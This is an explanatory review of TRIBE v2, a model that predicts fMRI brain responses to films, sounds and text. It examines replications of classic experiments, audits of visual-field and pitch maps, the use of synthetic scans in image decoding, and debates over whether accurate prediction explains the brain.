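The last two rows come from a task in which the words of a sentence flash on a screen one at a time. TRIBE v2 can't read, so d'Ascoli and colleagues translated the French sentences into English and turned them into synthetic speech. In the prediction for a ten-word sentence, activity begins in the primary auditory cortex after three seconds and then spreads through the language network. The researchers call this the expected response, but one would expect it from people listening to the sentence, and the volunteers were reading silently.

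Much of the mismatch cancels in the subtraction, because in both conditions the model receives speech and the volunteers read printed words. But a speech synthesiser gives sentences an intonation that lists of unrelated words lack, so the predicted difference between sentences and lists may include a response to that intonation, which the volunteers never heard. Running the model on the transcript without the audio embeddings would show how much the voice contributes.

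Translation is the biggest problem for the comparison of complex and simple sentences, because the original researchers controlled the grammar of the French sentences. An English translation can be easier or harder than its source and may have a different number of words. The correct prediction in Broca's area suggests that some of the difference in complexity survived translation, but a failure would have been hard to interpret.

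These replications suggest that the model distinguishes speech from other sounds, and connected language from isolated words, in roughly the right parts of the brain. They are less convincing as substitutes for the original experiments, because the model's input used different material in a different language and, in three of the five cases, a different sense.

### Working backwards from a brain area

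To test the model's visual areas, Bladon and Bent, of Duke University, chose a brain area and searched for the picture that TRIBE v2 predicted would excite it most, rather than choosing pictures and predicting the response. This is a common technique for studying image-recognition networks.

They start with a random picture and leave both V-JEPA 2 and TRIBE v2 unchanged. At each step they calculate how small changes to the picture would affect its score, then alter it in the direction that raises the score. After 3,000 steps they stop. For a target area $R$, the score is

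$$J=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{v\in R}\hat y_v-\frac{1}{|\bar R|}\sum_{v\in \bar R}\hat y_v-\lambda\lVert S\rVert^2$$

where $\bar R$ is the rest of the cortex and $S$ describes the picture as a sum of waves. The first term rewards a strong response in the target area. The second penalises pictures that excite the whole brain, and the last discourages very fine texture, to which such networks can react strongly although people see only noise.

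For the face area, all five random starts led to pictures with recognisable facial features, such as eyes, noses and jaws. For the middle temporal area (MT), which responds to motion, they led to streaks that resemble a long-exposure photograph. The pictures for the early visual areas contain small edges and become two to three times coarser from V1 to V4, as neuroscientists would expect. This is compatible with patch averaging, because the model can still distinguish a picture full of fine edges from one with coarse edges.

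However, the early areas are not cleanly separated. The picture for V2 excites V1 slightly more than V2, and the picture for V3 excites V4 more than V3.

The place area produced only parallel straight lines, and Bladon and Bent decline to interpret them as scenes. The model may therefore predict a strong response to photographs of places partly because rooms and buildings contain many straight lines. We can't tell from its success with the place pictures from Individual Brain Charting whether it responds to scenes as such. One could check by showing the model line patterns that depict nothing and landscapes without straight edges.

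The optimised face picture raises the predicted activity of the face area to 0.34, compared with 0.08 for a photograph of a face, 0.04 for a drawing and −0.02 for random noise, though Bladon and Bent tried only one photograph and one drawing. The search finds extreme patterns that raise the model's prediction more than any real face does, so they may not be the images that most activate the human face area.

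The two researchers did not test these pictures on people in a scanner. They judged the pictures by eye, knowing which brain area each one was for, and for their figure they replaced one of the faces with the clearest one their method had produced. Their setup may also differ slightly from Meta's, because they gave TRIBE v2 the output of two single layers of V-JEPA 2, whereas Meta's code appears to average groups of layers.

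A still picture can't show whether the model's MT responds to motion or only to streaks that suggest it. That requires moving stimuli.

### Strawa's audit

Strawa's audit used moving stimuli and has a stricter design than Meta's replications. He wrote down what he expected to find, and why, before running TRIBE v2.

He predicted that the model would have no map of the angle around the centre of gaze, and no difference between the left and right sides of the visual field, because of patch averaging. He expected a partial map of eccentricity, the distance from the centre of gaze, since a larger ring changes the picture as a whole. He also expected motion to work, because V-JEPA 2 is a video network. He left the question of a pitch map open. (He mentions an earlier pilot run with the tones but no public registration of the predictions, so readers have to take the order of events on trust.)

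He checked his analysis on two versions of the artificial stand-in. One had maps of the visual field and of pitch. The other had neither and responded only to features of the whole picture and to whether there was sound. A valid analysis should find the maps in the first version and none in the second.

| Test | Stand-in with maps | Stand-in without maps | TRIBE v2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference between opposite and same side of the visual field, V1 (effect size) | 2.73 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
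| Angle around the centre of gaze (correlation with human map) | 0.997 | −0.01 | −0.024 |
| Eccentricity (correlation with human map) | 0.991 | 0.01 to 0.12 | −0.129 |
| Pitch gradient in primary auditory cortex (correlation with position) | −0.99 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| Spread of preferred pitch (octaves) | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.14 |
| Moving minus static dots in MT+ (effect size) | 3.95 | 3.90 | 4.31 |

An effect size here is a difference divided by its typical variation, so 0.05 is negligible and 4 is very large. Strawa built the motion response into both versions of the stand-in. On the other tests, TRIBE v2 closely resembles the stand-in without maps.

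He used a spin test to check whether a match with the human map could be a coincidence. The test wraps the predicted map around a sphere, rotates it at random many times and compares the unrotated map's correlation with those of the rotated maps. Rotation keeps neighbouring values similar, which simple significance tests on brain maps don't account for. For the angle map, the p-value was 0.595, so most random rotations matched the human map at least as well as the real prediction did.

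The angle map result also held with narrower and wider wedges, with smaller and larger patterns, and without an audio track. Strawa repeated the pitch test with tones adjusted to sound equally loud, in case the vertices all preferred whichever tone was loudest, but the gradient was still missing. Primary auditory cortex has only about 45 vertices on this mesh, but they were enough to recover the stand-in's pitch map.

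One measurement doesn't fit. The rotating wedge passes each location once per turn but has the same orientation twice, because a wedge pointing up is aligned like one pointing down. A once-per-turn response therefore suggests sensitivity to position, and a twice-per-turn response suggests sensitivity to orientation. Strawa compared the strength of the two rhythms in V1 to V3. The once-per-turn rhythm made up 74% of the total for TRIBE v2, 60% for the stand-in with maps and 48% for the one without.

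So the predictions vary with the wedge's position, but they don't form a map. Strawa suggests that predicted activity across all of early visual cortex may rise and fall together once per turn, or that the predictions may contain some coarse information about position that his other tests miss. Either way, a researcher couldn't use the predictions to find out which part of the visual field a vertex responds to.

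### The unstable eccentricity map

With the default rings, there was no sign of an eccentricity map. When Strawa drew the rings differently, one appeared:

| Rings | Correlation with human map | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default, reaching 10 degrees | −0.13 | 0.724 |
| Same stimulated area at every distance | 0.47 | 0.014 |
| Reaching 5 degrees | 0.44 | 0.012 |
| Reaching 20 degrees | 0.76 | 0.001 |

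TRIBE v2 receives pixels but no viewing distance, so its input doesn't correspond to a fixed number of degrees of visual angle. Changing the nominal size only changes how the rings are drawn, and a real map of the visual field shouldn't appear or disappear because of that.

Strawa's preferred explanation is that the vertices respond to some property of the whole picture that changes as the ring grows. For example, if the checkerboard's squares get larger towards the edge, a vertex that responds most strongly to coarse patterns will seem to be tuned to the outer visual field. The total stimulated area can't fully explain the effect, which persisted when he held that area constant. He names ring width, check size and closeness to the edge of the frame as candidates, but hasn't tested them separately.

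He treats the result as unresolved and doesn't rule out a weak but real eccentricity signal. The case is a warning for anyone who runs experiments on the model, because someone who had tried only the 20-degree rings would have found a correlation of 0.76 and could reasonably have reported that TRIBE v2 has a map of eccentricity.

### Motion, and the causes of the failures

Strawa got his clearest positive result with motion. Of the 1% of vertices that responded most selectively to moving dots, 22% lay in MT+, which covers 0.42% of the cortex. These vertices, about 45 in total, make up over half of MT+. The effect size was 4.31 inside MT+ and 0.67 elsewhere.

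Without the silent audio track, the share halved and the effect size in MT+ fell to 3.25. Removing the track changes the model's input, because a silent track still goes through the audio network and produces an embedding, while a missing track leaves zeros. Researchers who compare experiments with TRIBE v2 need to know whether each one used a silent track or no track.

Strawa groups the failures by how well he can explain them. He thinks the visual-field failure most likely comes from the architecture, which averages patches, so more training of the same design shouldn't fix it. He infers this from the published description and hasn't tested it by changing the model.

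He doesn't know the cause for pitch, because the audio features go through no comparable averaging over frequencies. He suspects the training material, but also that the audio network may represent pitch poorly or that later stages may lose it. Another possible cause is that the released settings leave out each network's early layers, where an audio network probably represents pitch most directly. Retraining TRIBE v2 with those layers would be a fairly simple way to test this.

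TRIBE v2 does well on tests of what a stimulus contains and badly on tests of its location or frequency. Meta's replications all test content, which is one reason their results look so much better than Strawa's maps.

### Bubble charts and surface charts

The experiments so far use stimuli that neuroscientists designed to have large and well-known effects. *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?* (Nasirzadeh Orang and While, 2026) uses a more obscure experiment, a 2018 study by Walden and colleagues. In that study, 20 people looked at data charts in a scanner and answered multiple-choice questions about them. Some were bubble charts, which show each data point as a separate bubble, and others were surface charts, which show the same data as a three-dimensional landscape.

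Nasirzadeh Orang and While, of Youngstown State University, obtained the original images, 60 matched pairs in colour and 60 in greyscale. They turned each image into a three-second silent video and used the first predicted map, which already allows for the five-second delay. For each pair, they subtracted the bubble chart's predicted map from the surface chart's, then averaged the differences. The human study had reported 14 clusters of cortex in which one type of chart produced more activity than the other. They checked whether the model predicted more activity for the same type of chart in each cluster.

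It did so in 11 of the 14, with seven of nine correct for colour and four of five for greyscale. Grouping their results by location gives:

| Location | Clusters | Same direction as in people | Size of predicted difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Occipital lobe and fusiform area | 8 | 7 | 0.019 to 0.142 |
| Frontal lobe and anterior cingulate | 5 | 4 | 0.011 to 0.021 |
| Parietal lobe | 1 | 0 | 0.038 |

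Guessing by coin flip would get 11 or more of the 14 clusters right about 3% of the time if the clusters were independent. The true chance is higher because several clusters are close together or appear in both experiments, so one lucky guess can count more than once.

Direction is also a lenient measure, because a prediction of +0.012 counts as a success even if people showed a large positive difference. Most of the model's predictions for an ordinary video lie between −0.35 and 0.54, so the frontal differences are tiny. Nasirzadeh Orang and While chose direction because the human results are z-scores based on variation between people, which a single deterministic prediction lacks.

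In the colour experiment, some of the predicted difference may come from how the model's software resizes the images. A surface chart can't show as many dimensions as a bubble chart, so the colour version places two surfaces side by side. This image is wider, so the software squeezes it more than the bubble chart when it resizes both to a square. The greyscale charts don't have this problem, and the agreement there was similar.

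The clear disagreement is in the left superior parietal lobe. In the original colour experiment, bubble charts produced more activity there than surface charts. The model predicts the reverse, with surface charts ahead by 0.038 in colour and by 0.146 in greyscale, although the human study reported no cluster there for greyscale. Nasirzadeh Orang and While suspect a limitation of the model, because the parietal lobe handles spatial vision and the missing questions don't readily explain the reversal. The loss of position could be that limitation, since a bubble chart conveys much of its data through where the bubbles are. But the missing questions may matter more than they allow, because people who have to find an answer in a bubble chart must move their attention from one bubble to the next, and the model wasn't given that task.

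### No way to set a task

The volunteers in the chart study saw a question along with the chart, but TRIBE v2 received only the chart. Nasirzadeh Orang and While left the questions out because the model has no input for instructions. Adding the question as text would simulate a person hearing it while looking at the chart. Printing it in the image wouldn't help much either, because the model doesn't extract written questions from pictures.

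Many classic experiments keep the stimulus the same and change only the participant's task, for example by asking people to attend to the faces in a series of pictures and then to the houses. TRIBE v2 can't replicate these experiments. It would receive identical input in both conditions and predict identical responses, so the contrast between them would be exactly zero.

Nasirzadeh Orang and While suggest adding a spoken question to see whether the frontal differences grow. But a larger difference would be hard to interpret, because it could come from the extra speech rather than the task. d'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats the brain as a passive observer. To predict the effect of a task, the model would probably need training scans of people performing different tasks on the same stimuli, and an input that identifies the task.

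## What are the predictions good for, and do they explain the brain?

Meta proposes three broad uses for TRIBE v2: testing theories without scanning people, building better AI systems, and speeding up the treatment of neurological disorders. d'Ascoli and colleagues add two more practical ones. Researchers could screen experiments on the model before they book a scanner, and they could increase the statistical power of datasets they already have. (The licence excludes commercial versions of all five.)

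| Proposed use | What researchers have tried |
| --- | --- |
| Testing theories without people | Mostly repeats of experiments with known results |
| Screening experiments | Nothing in Meta's paper |
| Adding to existing datasets | Decoding pictures from the scans of eight people |
| Better AI systems | Nothing in Meta's paper |
| Neurological disorders | Nothing in Meta's paper, and no training data from patients |

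Screening seems the most natural use of the predictions. A researcher with 200 candidate film clips could use the model to pick the 20 with the largest predicted effect, then scan people watching only those. The scans will show if the model was wrong about any of the 20, but if it wrongly predicts no effect for a clip, nobody runs the experiment and the mistake goes unnoticed. A researcher who relied on TRIBE v2 this way would not have looked for the brain's maps of the visual field and of pitch, which are well established in people but missing from the model's predictions.

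Using the predictions to add statistical power is riskier. Suppose 20 people have an average response of 0.2 at some vertex, with a standard deviation of 1. The t-statistic, which is the average divided by its uncertainty, is 0.9, far too low to count as evidence. Now add 80 synthetic "participants". The model predicts the same response for everyone, so if it predicts 0.2, the t-statistic rises to about 4.6, even though no one else was scanned. d'Ascoli and colleagues don't propose this procedure, but they don't explain how the predictions would add power.

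AI designers already have a method called brain-tuning, which *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) describes as aligning a language model's internal representations with recorded brain activity. TRIBE v2's predictions would be a doubtful substitute for the recordings, because they are computed from the embeddings of existing AI models such as Llama and V-JEPA 2. A network tuned on the predictions might mostly learn to imitate those models.

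### Synthetic scans as training data

The best-supported use of the predictions is in decoding pictures from brain scans. Decoders need thousands of scans from the same person, and few laboratories can afford that many. In *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation*, a team at Meta tested whether predicted scans could substitute for the missing real ones.

TRIBE v2 takes video as input, not still images, so the researchers turned each photograph into a three-second video in which every frame is the same. For each one, they kept only the brain map predicted for five seconds after the photograph appears. Slowly panning and zooming across the photograph, or showing it for five seconds instead of three, made little difference to the results.

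They then mixed these maps with real scans from two public datasets, using four people from each. If $N$ is the number of real training scans for a person, $p$ the share of them that the researchers kept, and $a$ the number of synthetic scans per real one, the training set contains

$$n_{\text{real}}=pN,\qquad n_{\text{synthetic}}=a\,p\,N$$

In the Natural Scenes Dataset, $N$ is 9,000. With $p=10\%$ and $a=8$, the decoder trains on 900 real scans and 7,200 synthetic ones. The synthetic scans are for photographs the person never saw.

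The main decoder is a ridge regression that converts a brain map into the embedding of a photograph. In the retrieval test, the researchers give the decoder only real scans, compare each output with the embeddings of all the test photographs, and count a success if the right one is among the ten closest.

| Ridge decoder | Natural Scenes Dataset | BOLD5000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scanner | 7 tesla | 3 tesla |
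| Scan time for all real training data | 10 hours | 13.3 hours |
| Score with 10% of the real data and eight times as many synthetic scans | 43% of full-data score | 89% of full-data score |
| Real data needed for about 90% of full-data score | 50% (5 hours) | 10% (1.3 hours) |
| Real data needed to match full-data score | 70% (7 hours) | 30% (4 hours) |

The largest relative gain on the Natural Scenes Dataset was 53%. The paper's headline figure of 68% presumably comes from BOLD5000, where the gains were larger. Gains on both datasets were largest with 10% of the real data and eight synthetic scans for each real one. These figures imply that the synthetic scans raised the score from about 28% to 43% of the full-data level on the Natural Scenes Dataset, and from about 53% to 89% on BOLD5000.

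The percentages make the BOLD5000 results look somewhat better than they are, because that dataset has only 112 test photographs. A random guess puts the right one in the top ten 9% of the time, compared with 1% for the 1,000 photographs in the other dataset. The savings in hours also depend on how full data is defined. People in the Natural Scenes Dataset saw each photograph three times, but the researchers kept only one of the three scans, chosen at random. Averaging all three would reduce the noise and make the real data harder to match.

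### Where the gains stop

With ridge regression, adding synthetic scans helped most at about eight per real scan on the Natural Scenes Dataset and at four to eight on BOLD5000. Beyond that, scores levelled off or fell.

The likely reason is that TRIBE v2 predicts a typical response, while the decoder has to work on one person's brain. A few thousand typical responses teach the decoder roughly which patterns go with which kinds of picture. But ridge regression gives every example equal weight, so with 16 synthetic scans for each real one, the person's own data has little influence. The researchers' error analysis fits this explanation. When real data was scarce, moderate amounts of synthetic data brought the average prediction closer to the right embedding, but at 16 to 1 it moved away again. Giving synthetic scans less weight might help, and the researchers list it as future work.

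A deep neural network, which is a stronger decoder than ridge regression, gained less. It needed 70% of the real data to reach 90% of the full-data score, and about 90% of the data to match that score, which saves roughly one hour of scanning in ten.

The researchers also tried to reconstruct pictures, using a generative decoder called DynaDiff and all the real scans from the Natural Scenes Dataset. Adding one synthetic scan per real scan raised the pixel correlation between the reconstructed and original pictures from 0.055 to 0.145. Seven of the eight quality measures improved for all four people. With two synthetic scans per real one, the scores fell back towards their levels without synthetic scans.

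The starting point was low, however, and a low score is easier to improve. *BrainJanus* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a pixel correlation of 0.322 for MindEye2, an established decoder, on the same 1,000 test pictures. Pictures generated from a written caption, with no brain data, reach 0.097. The comparison is rough because the decoders process the scans differently.

### Could leaked image information explain the gains?

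BrainJanus is a model that converts between brain scans, pictures and text, and its developers found a flaw in a common test of synthetic scans. In that test, a model turns a picture into a synthetic scan, a decoder turns the scan back into a picture, and a close match counts as evidence that the scan is realistic.

Wu and colleagues passed the test with a scan that has nothing to do with the brain. They took the picture's embedding, $e_1,\dots,e_d$, and added zeros until the list was as long as a scan:

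$$\text{fake scan}=(e_1,\;e_2,\;\dots,\;e_d,\;0,\;0,\;\dots,\;0)$$

The decoder only has to remove the zeros to recover the embedding. This trick scored 100% on four measures and 0.919 for pixel correlation, where MindSimulator, a serious attempt at synthesising scans, scored 0.201. When Wu and colleagues trained their own model without any direct link to image embeddings, pictures decoded from its synthetic scans scored 75.3% on one measure of meaning, compared with 94.4% for pictures decoded from real scans.

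The trick would not work in Meta's study because the test scans are real. A decoder that had learned to read an embedding from the start of each scan would fail, since real scans have ordinary brain activity there. The researchers also trained decoders on synthetic scans randomly reassigned to the wrong photographs. Decoders trained on the correct pairs did better in all eight people. With ridge regression, their average advantage was 0.8 to 2.6 percentage points on the Natural Scenes Dataset and 3.0 to 7.1 on BOLD5000, depending on the amount of synthetic data. So the gain depends on TRIBE v2 predicting something right about the brain's response to each photograph.

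The decoder still had a milder advantage, because the synthetic scans gave it extra practice on the kind of picture used in the test. Those scans are for photographs from COCO, a large public collection that also supplied all the pictures in the Natural Scenes Dataset and many of those in BOLD5000. A laboratory that studies responses to cartoons or X-rays might gain less.

Wu and colleagues' warning applies to anyone who decodes TRIBE v2's predictions. The model computes each predicted brain map from the picture's V-JEPA 2 embedding. A good reconstruction from such a map would show that V-JEPA 2 had captured the picture's content, which can be tested without brain data.

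### One model for many findings

d'Ascoli and colleagues hope for more than savings in scanner time. They argue that neuroscience has made progress by dividing the brain into specialities, so that one line of research ties motion to area V5, another ties faces to the fusiform gyrus, and nobody can easily combine the results. A single network that predicts all these responses would give the field a common framework. They compare this with structural biology, where AI models trained on large datasets took over from many small, separate efforts.

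They also argue that researchers can learn about the brain by experimenting on the model, since it can process thousands of versions of a stimulus, while a volunteer tires after an hour or two. Toneva makes a similar case for AI models in general. These models "were not built to explain the brain", she writes, but researchers can perturb and evolve them, much as biologists do with model organisms such as fruit flies.

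The comparison with structural biology is weaker than it looks, because a map of predicted brain activity is less often enough on its own. A chemist can use a predicted protein structure without knowing how the protein folds, but neuroscientists usually want to know what computation produced the activity.

It is also doubtful that putting many findings into one network unifies them. *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding*, in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, gives the drift-diffusion model as an example of real unification. In that model, a person collects noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold, then decides. The model began as a description of behaviour in simple perceptual tasks and later explained why certain neurons become steadily more active before a decision. The idea is simple enough to apply in more than one field. Nobody has yet extracted an idea of that kind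 from TRIBE v2's 177 million trained parameters.

But we can learn something about brains from the model's success with new people. *Why neural foundation models work*, also in The Transmitter, argues that when a model of neural activity generalises across animals, their brains must share some underlying structure. By the same reasoning, much of the response to a film must be shared by the people watching it. Researchers can also see this without a model, by correlating the viewers' scans with one another.

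### Accuracy and mechanism

A more specific objection is that TRIBE v2 doesn't model the signals that travel between brain areas, for example from V1 to V2. Its output layer predicts every vertex directly from the transformer's output, so setting all of V1 to zero would leave the prediction for V2 unchanged. The model therefore can't predict what happens to the rest of the brain when a stroke destroys Broca's area or a surgeon stimulates it, and such questions matter for neurological disorders. d'Ascoli and colleagues write that the model allows "interpreting neural function through intervention", but researchers can intervene only on the stimulus and the network's own parts, which don't correspond to parts of the brain.

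Two models can also predict similarly well for different reasons. Suppose a vertex responds only to faces, and voices in films correlate at 0.8 with faces on screen. In a noisy scan where a perfect face model scores 0.30, a model that uses only voices scores 0.24. That gap is small enough to miss, but the second model is wrong about what the vertex responds to and would fail on a silent film.

*Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026), from Harvard's Kempner Institute, reports that leading AI models seemed to predict monkeys' brain activity equally well until researchers used each one to design images that would control the firing of neurons. The monkeys' responses to these images then revealed differences between the models. Bladon and Bent designed images with TRIBE v2, but they did not take the decisive step of showing them to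 people in a scanner.

Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, doubts that an opaque model can explain anything. "You can't explain one black box with another black box," she told the student newspaper The Brown Daily Herald (*AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience*, 2026). d'Ascoli and colleagues concede that deep networks can obscure the premises of their predictions, but point to the familiar brain networks they found in the output layer. TRIBE v2 is easier to inspect than a brain, since anyone can read every weight and rerun any experiment. That helps only if people study the model, and nobody has yet found out why the pitch map is missing, for instance.

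### A viewer without a body

d'Ascoli and colleagues call it a "more fundamental limitation" that their model treats the brain as a passive observer. It takes in a film and returns a response, and nothing it predicts ever affects what comes next. A person's actions do. A simple way to write the difference is

$$\text{TRIBE v2:}\quad \hat y=f(s)\qquad\qquad \text{Living brain:}\quad x_{t+1}=F(x_t,s_t),\quad s_{t+1}=H(s_t,a(x_t))$$

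Here $s$ is the sensory input, $x$ is the state of the brain and $a$ is the action the brain chooses. The action changes the next input, which changes the brain's state, and the loop repeats.

The loop matters even for someone lying still in a scanner, because their eyes still move. If one viewer looks at the actor's face and another at the gun on the table, their visual areas receive different input from the same frame. TRIBE v2 receives the whole frame and no information about where anyone is looking. It also has no input for touch, smell, balance, hunger, intentions or memories from before the film.

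CATNIP Lab's *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience* argues that this is a reason to use a different kind of model, because a network that captures brain recordings at scale does not by itself explain how behaviour arises. The lab wants models that have a body and an environment, are organised around a controller that pursues goals, and have internal parts that match identifiable parts of the biology. The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* suggests building such models in modules. For example, all the brain's commands to the muscles pass through motor neurons, so one team could model what happens before that point and another what happens after. The essay acknowledges that there is still a wide gap between this aim and current practice.

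These are good objections to TRIBE v2 as a theory of the brain. They matter less when it is used to predict scans of people watching films, since those people hardly act. More training on the same kind of data won't remove the limitation, because volunteers who lie still and watch *Friends* provide almost no examples of action.

### Brunton and Mineault

On 11 November 2026, *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between Bing Wen Brunton, of the University of Washington, and the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), they discussed whether good predictions of brain activity bring neuroscientists closer to an explanation of it, and whether a model has to include the body to provide one. The article names Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink among the groups that released or started building such models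 in 2026. The debate concerns the whole approach, not TRIBE v2 in particular.

A few months earlier, both had published work that bears on these questions. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected a wiring diagram of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body. The worm's neurons received signals from the fly's senses, and a trained network translated the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one. The researchers call the result "biologically meaningless", because no worm brain ever controlled a fly, and they warn that a model can produce realistic behaviour without realistic biology.

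Their experiment shows that a model can match data well because of its trained part, whatever its biological parts are. It also shows that adding a body isn't enough, since the sphinx has one. Brunton and her colleagues still think that virtual animals can powerfully complement experiments if their components, and the connections between them, are based on biology.

The lesson applies to TRIBE v2 to some extent, although the researchers were writing about simulated animals. TRIBE v2's transformer and output layer are flexible enough to turn many kinds of input into a plausible brain map. One could test how much the pretrained networks matter by replacing them with networks with random weights and training the rest as before.

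Mineault (2026) reviews how a set of predictions from 2014 turned out in *The Future of the Brain, past and present*. He credits advances in AI with giving neuroscientists better atlases, tools and models for understanding the human brain, but finds that turning neuroscience into treatments "continues to be hard". That is a reason to temper Meta's hopes for neurological disorders, though he wasn't writing about those hopes.

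### The "digital twin"

Meta's announcement describes TRIBE v2 as "a digital twin of human neural activity". In engineering, a digital twin is usually a model of one particular object, such as a jet engine, that engineers keep updating with measurements from that object. Neuroscientists use the phrase more loosely. Weiler's *Building AI simulations of the human brain* applies it to a model of the mouse visual cortex that predicts how neurons respond to new images. Stanford is planning a digital twin of the human brain, based on data that scientists will collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes open questions about whether it is feasible or useful.

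TRIBE v2 isn't a twin in the engineering sense. The released model predicts the same maps for everyone who watches a film, whether for the first or second time. Users can't enter a person's age, health or earlier scans. Even in the looser sense, it is a twin only of the fMRI signal in the cortex, and the match is partial. On the dataset with the clearest signal, its predictions have a correlation of about 0.4 with the group's average response. *Predicting the brain is not understanding it*, a commentary in the newspaper The Goan, calls this "meaningful, but a long way from fidelity".

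The decoding study is a practical test of whether TRIBE v2's predictions can replace real scans of the people in the Natural Scenes Dataset. When trained only on the predictions, the ridge decoder did no better than chance on the real scans. The deep decoder beat chance, so the predictions have something in common with each person's responses, but good results still required real scans from that person. In the same paper, Meta's researchers explain that the synthetic responses don't reflect each individual's anatomy and peculiarities.

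Fine-tuning the model on someone's scans would bring it closer to a twin of that person, but they would have to be scanned first. The TRIBE v2 paper uses the more modest phrase "digital model". "Model of the typical response" would be an even more accurate description of the downloadable weights.
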